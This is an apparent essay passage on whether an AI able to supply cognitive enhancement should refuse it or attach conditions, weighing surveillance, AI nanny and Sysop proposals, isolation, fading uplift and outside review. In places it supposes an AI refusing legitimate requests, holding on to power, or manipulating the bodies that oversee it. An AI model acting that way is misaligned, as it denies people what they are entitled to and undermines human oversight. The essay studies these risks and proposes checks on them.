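Defenders, such as physicians who design vaccines, often need knowledge that an attacker could use. A supplier that enhanced defenders first would therefore have to let them see or work out some of the facts it was withholding from everyone else. If they published those facts to help other defenders, the facts would no longer be secret.

Esvelt criticises projects that look for viruses able to cause pandemics and plan to publish what they find. The researchers want to prepare for natural outbreaks, but he argues that the results would give attackers information they lack. He proposes delaying access to dangerous information and materials while countries build systems to detect outbreaks and block infection.

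Most of the defences Esvelt favours don't require anyone to know which virus is coming. Laboratories could look for any genetic sequence spreading exponentially, instead of testing for known diseases. Essential workers could wear comfortable, reliable respirators, which would let them keep food, water and power running. Buildings could have germicidal lamps, which he says can remove more than 90 per cent of airborne and surface pathogens within seconds and appear harmless to people. He prefers such measures partly because a virus can spread faster than anyone can distribute a vaccine.

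These measures largely avoid the objection in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, at least for pandemics, because the builders don't have to foresee the particular danger or learn attack methods that they might later leak. But the measures also weaken the case for enhancing the builders, because much of the work is manufacturing respirators and installing lamps, which better reasoning would speed up only a little.

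Suppose that design takes only the first year of a three-year project, and that enhancement makes design ten times faster. The project then takes 2.1 years instead of one. If the searchers are unenhanced, the builders have a 4.1 per cent chance of losing the race, only slightly better than the 5.8 per cent they would have without enhancement. The supplier might as well put protections first and hire more people to install the lamps.

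### When a defender defects

Someone who builds defenses may misuse what they learn on the job. The FBI concluded that an Army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines sent the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States. He died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a defender who had the skill, the material and a good reason to be in the laboratory.

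Others leak because they think it is right. Klaus Fuchs, one of the scientists the Allies had trusted to build the atomic bomb, passed a description of it to the Soviet Union.

Even a small risk of this kind can cancel the advantage of enhancing builders. Suppose the supplier enhances 100 builders, and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of leaking or misusing a dangerous fact. The chance that either a builder or an outside searcher causes trouble during the one-year project is then about 11 per cent. When protections came first, the chance was 5.8 per cent, even though the project took three years.

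To do better than that, the supplier would have to keep each builder's chance below about one in 2,500 per year. If the project took 2.1 years because much of the work was physical, the limit would be about one in 12,000. These limits are demanding, and nobody has measured how often enhanced people would break such a trust. The calculation also covers only the time before the protection is ready. Afterwards the builders are still enhanced and can discover other dangers that nobody has protection against.

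A smaller group of builders would help, because each of ten people could be ten times as risky as each of a hundred without raising the total risk. Ten people would also be easier to screen thoroughly, but they might take longer, which would give outside searchers more time.

Organisations often protect a secret by giving each person only part of it. This works less well with enhanced builders, because someone who knows part of a derivable fact may work out the rest. Dividing control over materials among several people would be more reliable.

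### Dangers without a good protection

Some harms may have no workable defence. Bostrom writes that if no technology can protect against a destructive one, and people keep the ability to use it, the world becomes permanently vulnerable. Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin "dominant" if it is extremely difficult to defend against whatever else people have invented. His example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface. He considers this implausible, but thinks the only protection would be to suppress the branches of science that led to it.

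Against such a danger, putting protections first would mean waiting forever, because enhancement would never become safe by that standard. With the twenty unenhanced searchers, there is a 63 per cent chance that somebody finds the fact within fifty years. If everyone is enhanced, the chance reaches 63 per cent in five years, so waiting would delay that level of risk by 45 years.

The defenders could instead guard a chokepoint, a material, machine or permission that the attacker needs. Esvelt estimates that secure, universal screening of synthetic DNA orders could cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. In the race with enhanced searchers and slow builders, a similar measure that left only one finder in 100 able to act would cut the chance of a usable discovery from 45 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

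That may be too generous, because an enhanced attacker would also be better at finding a way around the chokepoint. The measure also works only if nearly every supplier takes part. Getting them to do so depends largely on diplomacy and inspection, so enhancing a few inventors might help little.

The supplier can't know in advance whether a missing defence is impossible or just hard to build. If it waits for a defence against every imaginable danger, it will never enhance anybody. It has to choose which dangers are likely enough to justify a delay, and how long it will wait if the builders make no progress.

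### Power held by early recipients

Any small group that received the enhancement early might try to keep its power. Builders would also have a respectable argument for keeping it, since they would be guarding secrets that nobody else was supposed to know yet.

Defenders who are enhanced first might also have to control other people. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom imagines that one laboratory has invented a machine that can build almost any structure atom by atom, including robots that copy themselves and destroy the biosphere. Other laboratories will soon have the machine too, and no defence exists. He argues that responsible countries would have to stop the machine from spreading until they had deployed countermeasures, using force if necessary against countries that refused to cooperate. He treats this as a last resort. Still, whoever had the machine first would have the power to restrict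 everyone else and a strong reason to do so.

If the builders also decide when the protection is ready, every delay extends their advantage. The supplier could reduce this conflict of interest by setting a test in advance and letting outsiders carry it out. It could also set a date for wider release, much as many researchers do when they find a software flaw. They tell only the maker at first, then publish after a fixed period, often 90 days, even if the maker hasn't fixed it. A fixed date prevents the builders from keeping a monopoly indefinitely, but the protection may not be ready by then.

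A short head start may have only a modest effect on wealth. If the builders' savings grow by 10 per cent a year and everyone else's by 5 per cent, builders who started out equally rich will be about 26 per cent richer after five years and two and a half times as rich after twenty. Their influence could last longer than the difference in growth, because a builder who has become head of a laboratory doesn't lose the post when her colleagues are enhanced.

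Others might never catch up if the supplier keeps improving the enhancement and gives each version to the builders first. People who rely on open AI models, for example, remain months behind even though those models have become much more capable, because the best closed models have improved too. The supplier could instead hold the builders at one level until everyone else had the chance to reach it. It could also recruit builders from many countries, so that no government or company controlled the whole group.

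An aligned AI might not need human builders. If it could develop the protection itself in one year, the chance of losing the race would be the same 2 per cent, and there would be no group of a hundred enhanced people who might leak dangerous information or keep their advantage (see "What an aligned AI could do short of refusing"). Enhancing builders first makes most sense if human researchers can contribute something the AI can't, or if people don't trust the AI to build their defences alone.

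## What an aligned AI could do short of refusing

A chemist asks the AI for a large uplift. She wants to find a catalyst that makes fertiliser without natural gas, a problem she has worked on for twenty years. She has a well-equipped laboratory and knows how to use it, so premise 3, that knowledge is nearly enough to act on, is closest to true for trained people like her. The AI has no reason to distrust her, but it can't foresee what she will want in thirty years, and ten million other people have asked for the same uplift.

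The AI has several options between refusing them all and giving them everything they want.

| Option | What the chemist gets | Premise it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Guard materials and actions | Uplift, with limits on what she can buy and do | 3: knowing is nearly enough to act |
| Block serious harm directly | Uplift, under an AI that can stop her | 3 |
| Supply answers | The catalyst, without the uplift | Avoids 4 and 5, because nobody's general cognition rises |
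| Enhance her in isolation | Uplift, but no direct way to affect the outside world | 3, and partly 6 |
| Agree terms | Uplift that lapses, with monitoring | 6: some recipients would misuse or spread a result |
| Enhance many people together | Uplift, with equally able neighbours | 6 |

### Guarding materials and actions

The AI could leave people's thoughts alone and guard the materials that a harmful act needs. Governments already do this with uranium, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, takes a similar approach. It lists toxic chemicals and their ingredients, and member states must declare certain activities involving them and admit inspectors.

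A list covers only the substances someone thought to include. When attackers used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists didn't include that family of chemicals, and member states added it the following year. The treaty still banned the attack because it forbids the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but routine declarations and inspections depend on the lists. An enhanced chemist might think of a substance that isn't on any list.

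Bostrom suggests a stricter arrangement for biology, in which a few closely monitored companies would make DNA for customers, who could no longer buy their own synthesis machines. The AI could do the same for chemistry. The chemist would send her designs to its laboratory, which would judge each compound by its effects and make only the safe ones. But she would have to wait for each approval, and Luuk's simulation suggests that such delays hold back the ablest people proportionally more than others. If she had to test a hundred candidates in sequence and each approval took a month, she would spend more than eight years waiting.

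Bostrom thinks only extremely effective policing would work against a weapon made from materials found everywhere. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to a computer. Software flags suspicious activity to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. It might also nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes.

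The tag has an advantage over screening because it detects preparations for an attack and doesn't have to predict anyone's motives decades ahead. But it would have to be extremely reliable. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use an easy city-destroying weapon whatever the punishment. One in a million is 8,000 people worldwide, so if each tried once and the tags stopped 99.9 per cent of them, eight cities would still be destroyed.

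The tags would also produce eight million false alarms a year if they wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000 annually. An officer could settle most of these with a question, but Bostrom also mentions a much harsher policy of imprisoning anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. At that threshold, a state could lock up 99 innocent people for every real attacker. He thinks the public would probably support something similar after losing a few cities.

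Bostrom doesn't claim that such surveillance would be good overall. It could help a despot crush a rebellion, and people who knew they were being recorded might be afraid to say anything unusual. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a self-described quick and tentative critique, concludes that worldwide surveillance isn't a good idea as things stand, partly because it could make totalitarian rule permanent.

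Timing makes the decision harder for governments. A surveillance system takes years to build, while a new discovery might give only hours or days of warning, so Bostrom considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly unused. Anyone who later seized power could switch it on. The supplier of cognitive enhancement has an easier problem because it decides when enhancement begins. It could build only the necessary guards and wait until they were in place before starting.

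### An AI that blocks serious harm

People might not need tags or police if the AI could stop a harmful act as it happened. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) calls this the Sysop Scenario, after the system operator who runs a shared computer. A benevolent superintelligent AI would act as an operating system for the whole solar system. People could do what they liked with the matter they controlled, but if they tried, for example, to turn it into a laser aimed at somebody's house, they would get the equivalent of an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admits that this sounds like a child's fantasy and expects the reality to be stranger.

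The chemist could have her uplift under a Sysop, since Yudkowsky hopes for a future in which everyone can keep growing in intelligence. She might even be free to publish a dangerous result, because nobody could use it to hurt anyone. The Sysop would make premise 3 false everywhere and, unlike Persson and Savulescu's God Machine, would do so without changing people's decisions.

However, everyone would depend on one system they couldn't switch off. If its idea of harm were slightly wrong, it might stop doctors from helping a dying patient to die, or adults from taking risks they had freely chosen, and nobody could go anywhere else. Yudkowsky accepts that a benevolent AI would reject the scenario if it turned out that no single power could be trusted, or that people's frustration at living under a Sysop outweighed the suffering it prevented. He treats these as factual questions, but the AI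 would answer them.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) considers Yudkowsky's plans extremely speculative and proposes a more limited guard. His AI nanny would be perhaps as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would run worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots, help abolish disease and scarcity, and prevent the development of technologies that threatened its work. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, raising its own intelligence quickly, or doing anything a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. Within 200 years it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI. Goertzel finds the idea rather offensive, but he compares the nanny to government, which he also dislikes and considers necessary.

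The chemist would probably do worse under the nanny than under the Sysop. A large uplift is just the sort of technology that could threaten the nanny's control, so its instructions would lead it to refuse her. The rule about majorities wouldn't help her if most people were happy to see her refused. (The nanny is also supposed to abolish involuntary death, so she might at least live to see the 200 years end.)

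### Whether the guard has to stay ahead

Goertzel considers how an AI nanny would recognise a technology cleverer than itself and stop it in time. He compares the nanny to a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. The comparison fails if the supervisor enhances the chimps. Once the chemist is as capable as the AI supervising her, she may be able to plan something it doesn't understand. Full parity with the AI, which some applicants want, may therefore be impossible for as long as anyone needs its supervision.

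How much more capable an AI guard must be than the people it guards against depends on what it is guarding. An inspector who counts kilograms of plutonium doesn't have to be a better physicist than the person who wants it, but an AI that approves new compounds has to work out what each one could do. The AI would have other advantages over the chemist proposing them, such as better sensors and the ability to run many copies of itself. But a million people, each slightly less able than the AI, might together think of something it had missed.

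An AI guard that keeps improving can let people improve too. Suppose it has to stay twice as capable as the people it guards, on some agreed scale, and its capability doubles every five years. The chemist could then always have the capability the AI had five years earlier, and she could keep improving as long as the AI did. Under Goertzel's nanny, which must not raise its own intelligence quickly, she would soon reach a limit and might stay there for the rest of the 200 years.

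Choosing an AI guard is hard because a more capable guard can safely allow people more uplift but is also harder for them to check.

### Answers instead of ability

The AI could find the catalyst itself and give it to the chemist. Her general cognition would stay the same, so this wouldn't make her any better at rederiving secrets. A general AI could also help in ways a narrow tool can't, such as by reading twenty years of her laboratory notes and telling her that she had been asking the wrong question.

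An AI that supplies answers reduces the harm done by waiting. In the earlier illustration, a five-year delay led to three million deaths that enhancement would have prevented. If the AI supplied nine-tenths of the missing cures, the toll would fall to 300,000. Counting only lives, the delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a disaster killing 1.2 billion people by more than 0.025 percentage points, a tenth of the previous threshold.

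The chemist can check some answers that she couldn't find herself. For example, she can put the catalyst in a reactor and measure how much ammonia comes out. Other answers are much harder to check. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, which favours human enhancement and calls for an end to the race to build superintelligent AI, points out that researchers can't check whether an AI's plan for making AI safe would work. It compares them to alchemists, who believed they knew how to make gold. The chemist would have much the same problem if she asked the AI whether it was right to withhold uplift.

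Answers and refusals that are harmless on their own could still add up to a dangerous hint, so the AI would have to keep track of what it had told a chemist and anyone she talked to. Since she would reason no better than before, this should be easier than doing the same for an enhanced chemist.

Some people also want the ability for its own sake. A chess player wouldn't want a machine to win her games for her, and a parent who wants to keep up with an enhanced child would get very little from this offer. The offer would suit the chemist if she mainly wants cheap fertiliser, but less so if she wants to be the person who understands how to make it.

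### Enhancement without the means to act

The AI could instead give the chemist the full uplift somewhere she couldn't affect the outside world, such as a sealed building or a simulated environment she lived in. She would lack what Luuk calls control. But he says that an agent has negligible impact if it can neither act on the world nor communicate, and preventing her from communicating is much harder. Her catalyst is no use to anybody unless she can send something out, but then she might also talk someone into helping her or hide a dangerous idea in an innocent-looking design.

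Yudkowsky assumes that a hostile superhuman AI would mean total loss for humanity even if people locked it in a basement with only a text terminal. The chemist isn't hostile, but anyone inspecting her messages would have to be able to follow her reasoning. The outside world would therefore still need a guard more capable than her, although it would have only one channel to watch.

Isolation would suit a mathematician better than a chemist, who needs experiments. The AI could simulate chemical reactions for her, but a simulation accurate enough to reveal a good catalyst might be accurate enough to test a poison. A simulated world could also contain victims. Yudkowsky worries about closed societies whose rulers create and torture conscious beings, so he expects the Sysop to intervene there too.

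The AI would also have to decide what would happen if she wanted to leave. If she left with the uplift, she would regain the means to act, and the protection would end. Never letting her leave would be imprisonment, however comfortable. She could agree in advance to return to her original ability and take out only notes the AI had inspected. She would then have an answer she had once understood, which is only a little better than being given one. She might also refuse to come out, because losing so much ability could feel like brain damage.

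### Uplift on agreed terms

The chemist might accept conditions to live and work normally. For example, she could let the AI inspect her laboratory and receive an uplift that faded after a year unless the AI renewed it. The AI wouldn't have to remove the uplift by force, and it would have to predict her motives for only a year at a time. She would still keep what she had learned.

Monitoring volunteers would also be less intrusive than making everybody wear a tag. With 10,000 recipients and the same false-alarm rate as before, one in 1,000 a year, there would be ten false alarms a year instead of eight million. However, inspecting the laboratory wouldn't be enough, because the chemist could tell a dangerous result to somebody who hadn't accepted the terms. The AI would have to monitor what she said as well, which is much more intrusive. If most people eventually accepted the terms, they would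 be living under something close to Bostrom's system.

Yudkowsky proposes similar conditions for an AI that improves itself, which he calls a controlled ascent. If a system normally made about 1,000 improvements a day, it would stop trying to improve after making 50,000 that its programmers hadn't checked, and would shut down at 51,000. The chemist's uplift could likewise pause until outsiders had examined what she had done with the last gain. Yudkowsky adds that beyond a certain point such safeguards have to be cooperative, because an AI that can notice and remove a safeguard will keep it only if it agrees with the purpose. The chemist could reach that point too, if she became brilliant enough to work out how to renew her own uplift.

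She might even have a good argument for doing so. She was less able when she accepted the terms, and she may now believe, perhaps correctly, that she misunderstood them. The AI could agree with her beforehand that she may argue for new terms before a panel, but that the old ones apply until the panel accepts her case. That would be fair only if the panel could follow her argument.

*Why would making humans smarter help?* is fairly optimistic about such arrangements. It says problems with enhanced people should be manageable if they start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence slowly and work in a well-designed institution, though it accepts that others may reasonably fear a power grab. But it describes people one or two steps beyond Einstein, with minds otherwise much like ours, so its optimism would be less reassuring the closer the chemist came to the AI's level.

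### Enhancing many people together

The AI could instead enhance a million people at once, so that every laboratory near the chemist's had colleagues as able as she was. They would understand her work better than any unenhanced inspector. If their checks on one another were enough, no one more capable would need to guard them, so this is the only option that might let people become as capable as the AI.

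Yudkowsky objects to a world of many independent powers. He imagines a large number of superintelligent AIs, each running its own society. Nearly all of them are good, but he argues that as their number grows, sooner or later one will attack the rest. If there were 1,000 independent powers, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor would be about 63 per cent.

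The risk would be much smaller if the powers could check one another. Suppose ten neighbours watch each power, and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of detecting and stopping an attack in time. An attack would then have about a 0.1 per cent chance of getting past all ten. But neighbours with the same enhancement may also miss the same kinds of attack. If one attack in twenty were of a kind that none of them would notice, the chance of success would rise to about 5 per cent.

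The calculation also assumes that neighbours who notice an attack can stop it. Yudkowsky thinks either attack or defence might win at the limits of technology. If attack wins, the neighbours may notice too late. If defence is impregnable, nobody can rescue the victims of a cruel ruler who hides behind it. Mutual checking therefore works best between those extremes, where people can survive a first attack and still intervene against the attacker. The AI could try to create these conditions by putting protections first, but it couldn't easily reverse the uplift of a million people if those protections failed.

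People outside the group would also have to trust a million neighbours far more capable than themselves. If the AI enhanced everyone who asked, fewer people would be left outside, but the larger group would contain more aggressors for the neighbours to stop.

### Freedom under a benevolent guard

The other options leave the AI able to overrule the chemist, even if it never does. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) discusses the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are free only if nobody can interfere with them arbitrarily. On this view, even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent ruler dominates people who can't effectively contest its decisions.

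*Digital Domination* (2025) similarly argues that the power to interfere, rather than actual interference, makes people unfree. It adds that interference isn't always unjust. For example, someone who unknowingly takes another passenger's favourite seat on the Metro upsets her plans without wronging her. A refusal might therefore be compatible with the chemist's freedom if she had some real control over how the AI used its power.

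A defender of the AI could reply that people often let someone more knowledgeable act for them. A trustee, for example, has a duty to manage a child's money for the child's benefit. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* finds trusteeship the most promising model for an AI with limited powers. But somebody has to be able to oversee a trustee and remove a bad one, which is difficult when the trustee is far more capable than everyone else. Withholding uplift makes this even harder, because people would need greater ability to judge whether the AI was right to withhold it.

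Yudkowsky and Goertzel both argue that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that an AI needn't share this weakness. That may be true of greed, but an AI might also hold on to power because it believed that only it could use power well. Goertzel answers the argument that any AI will seek power and resources by saying that it applies to AIs competing with rivals of similar strength, which the AI nanny wouldn't have. But an enhanced population would provide those rivals, so his answer works only while the nanny keeps everyone else well below its own level.

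### Reasons, evidence and end dates

When the AI tells the chemist that uplift would be dangerous, it gives the same explanation that an AI trying to keep power would give. Suppose she thinks the odds are nine to one that it is honest. If both kinds of AI would say this, hearing it leaves her odds at nine to one.

The AI would have to do something that a power-seeking AI would be less likely to do, such as letting an outside body overturn its refusals. If an honest AI had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing to this and a power-seeking one had a 10 per cent chance, its agreement would raise the odds that it is honest eightfold, to 72 to one. But a power-seeking AI would also agree if it expected to manipulate the outside body, so the agreement is good evidence only if it actually reduces the AI's power.

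The AI should also give the chemist a reason she can respond to. If it says only "security," she can't tell what would change the decision, or whether anything could. If it is worried about her laboratory, she could offer to work without one. If it trusts her but can't enhance ten million people safely, giving up the laboratory wouldn't help, but she could ask how it chooses whom to enhance first.

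Evidence is harder to provide, because the AI can't prove that a fact is dangerous by revealing it. It could publish the results of the rederivation tests suggested earlier for staged enhancement. It could also show the specific dangers to a few auditors from different countries, though they might not be able to tell a real danger from a convincing made-up one.

The AI could also let people check its reasons later. It would write them down in full, keep the document secret and publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that anyone with the document can calculate but nobody can feasibly turn back into the text. Once the danger had passed, it would release the document, and people could confirm that it matched the code. This would prove that the AI hadn't invented its reasons afterwards, although they might still be bad.

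Bostrom suggests limiting the guard's other powers by requiring several independent bodies to give permission before a surveillance system could operate, and by showing each official only the information needed for the job. He thinks this might be technically possible, but leaves open how likely it is in practice. An AI that built the system would know the system's weaknesses better than any of those bodies, so they would need their own experts and the power to switch it off.

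The AI also owes people some account of when the withholding will end. A nanny AI would delay the Singularity, the radical and unpredictable change that Goertzel expects from advanced technology. *Nanny AI*, by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, describes delays that last for a set time, until certain conditions are met, or permanently. Goertzel's 2011 proposal sets a limit of 200 years, which he calls somewhat arbitrary. The abstract of *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also allows for a nanny that prevents the Singularity forever.

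As with the builders' head start, a set date may arrive before the protections are ready, and someone other than the AI must judge whether conditions have been met. A permanent refusal is the hardest to justify because it assumes that no protection will ever be good enough and gives the chemist nothing to wait for.

A reasonable compromise would be to have each refusal expire after five years unless an outside body renewed it. Yudkowsky thinks that an AI could justify temporarily delaying its own improvement, but probably not permanently, and not through a series of short delays that only disguised a loss of nerve. Renewals could easily become such a series. If each had a 90 per cent chance of approval, the chance of ten in a row, covering fifty years, would be about 35 per cent. The body should therefore ask for new evidence each time, including what the AI had done since the last renewal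 to make uplift safer.

The drawback of fixed terms is that the AI will know more in five years than it does now. *Free to Optimize* describes its author's early objection to courts following precedent, that later judges have new facts and should be able to make better decisions. But if the AI could change the terms whenever it learned something, the chemist couldn't rely on them when planning her life. The AI could be free to shorten a refusal by itself but need outside permission to lengthen one.

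### The cases for refusal and for unconditional uplift

Refusal is a better option than the objections to it suggest. It treats everyone alike, and the AI doesn't have to judge anyone's character, read anyone's messages or enforce an agreement with someone who may become too capable to be held to it. The chemist keeps every ability she already has and can still get answers to her questions. The AI can also change its mind later, which it couldn't easily do after a permanent uplift.

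However, refusal would avoid the need for surveillance only if nobody else could supply uplift. If human scientists were close to developing it, the AI would have to either let them continue, which would make its refusal largely pointless, or stop them, which would require much of the policing that refusal seemed to avoid. Goertzel's AI nanny would have to stop them if their work threatened its other goals.

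People who favour unconditional uplift can point out that adults don't normally need permission to become cleverer. Universities don't put chemistry students under lifelong surveillance, although those students could also misuse what they learn. The comparison is weaker for an uplift large enough to let one graduate do what now takes a weapons laboratory, but it still shows that the AI has to justify the conditions it sets.

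Unconditional uplift might also protect people if an AI that seems aligned has a flaw that nobody is clever enough to see. *Why would making humans smarter help?* expresses the hope that people enhanced beyond Einstein would become much better at noticing their own mistakes, and they might notice the AI's too. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of a flaw that would end in catastrophe, and enhanced people would find and correct it half the time. Uplift would then reduce the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. If that were its only benefit, uplift would be worthwhile as long as misuse raised the risk of an equally bad outcome by less than that.

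Nobody can measure either figure now, and there are options between enhancing everyone and enhancing no one. A few thousand well-chosen people might find the flaw almost as reliably as a billion, with much less danger of misuse. They would have to be independent of the AI, which is difficult if it both chooses and enhances them. Outsiders could choose them instead and include some of the AI's critics.

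The most defensible offer to the chemist is probably the catalyst now, use of the AI's laboratory, and a modest cognitive enhancement that fades unless the AI renews it. An outside body would have to reconsider by a set date whether she can have more. She would lose little by accepting if she mainly wanted cheap fertiliser, but if she wanted to understand chemistry as well as the AI does, she would have to wait until people no longer needed a guard more capable than themselves.
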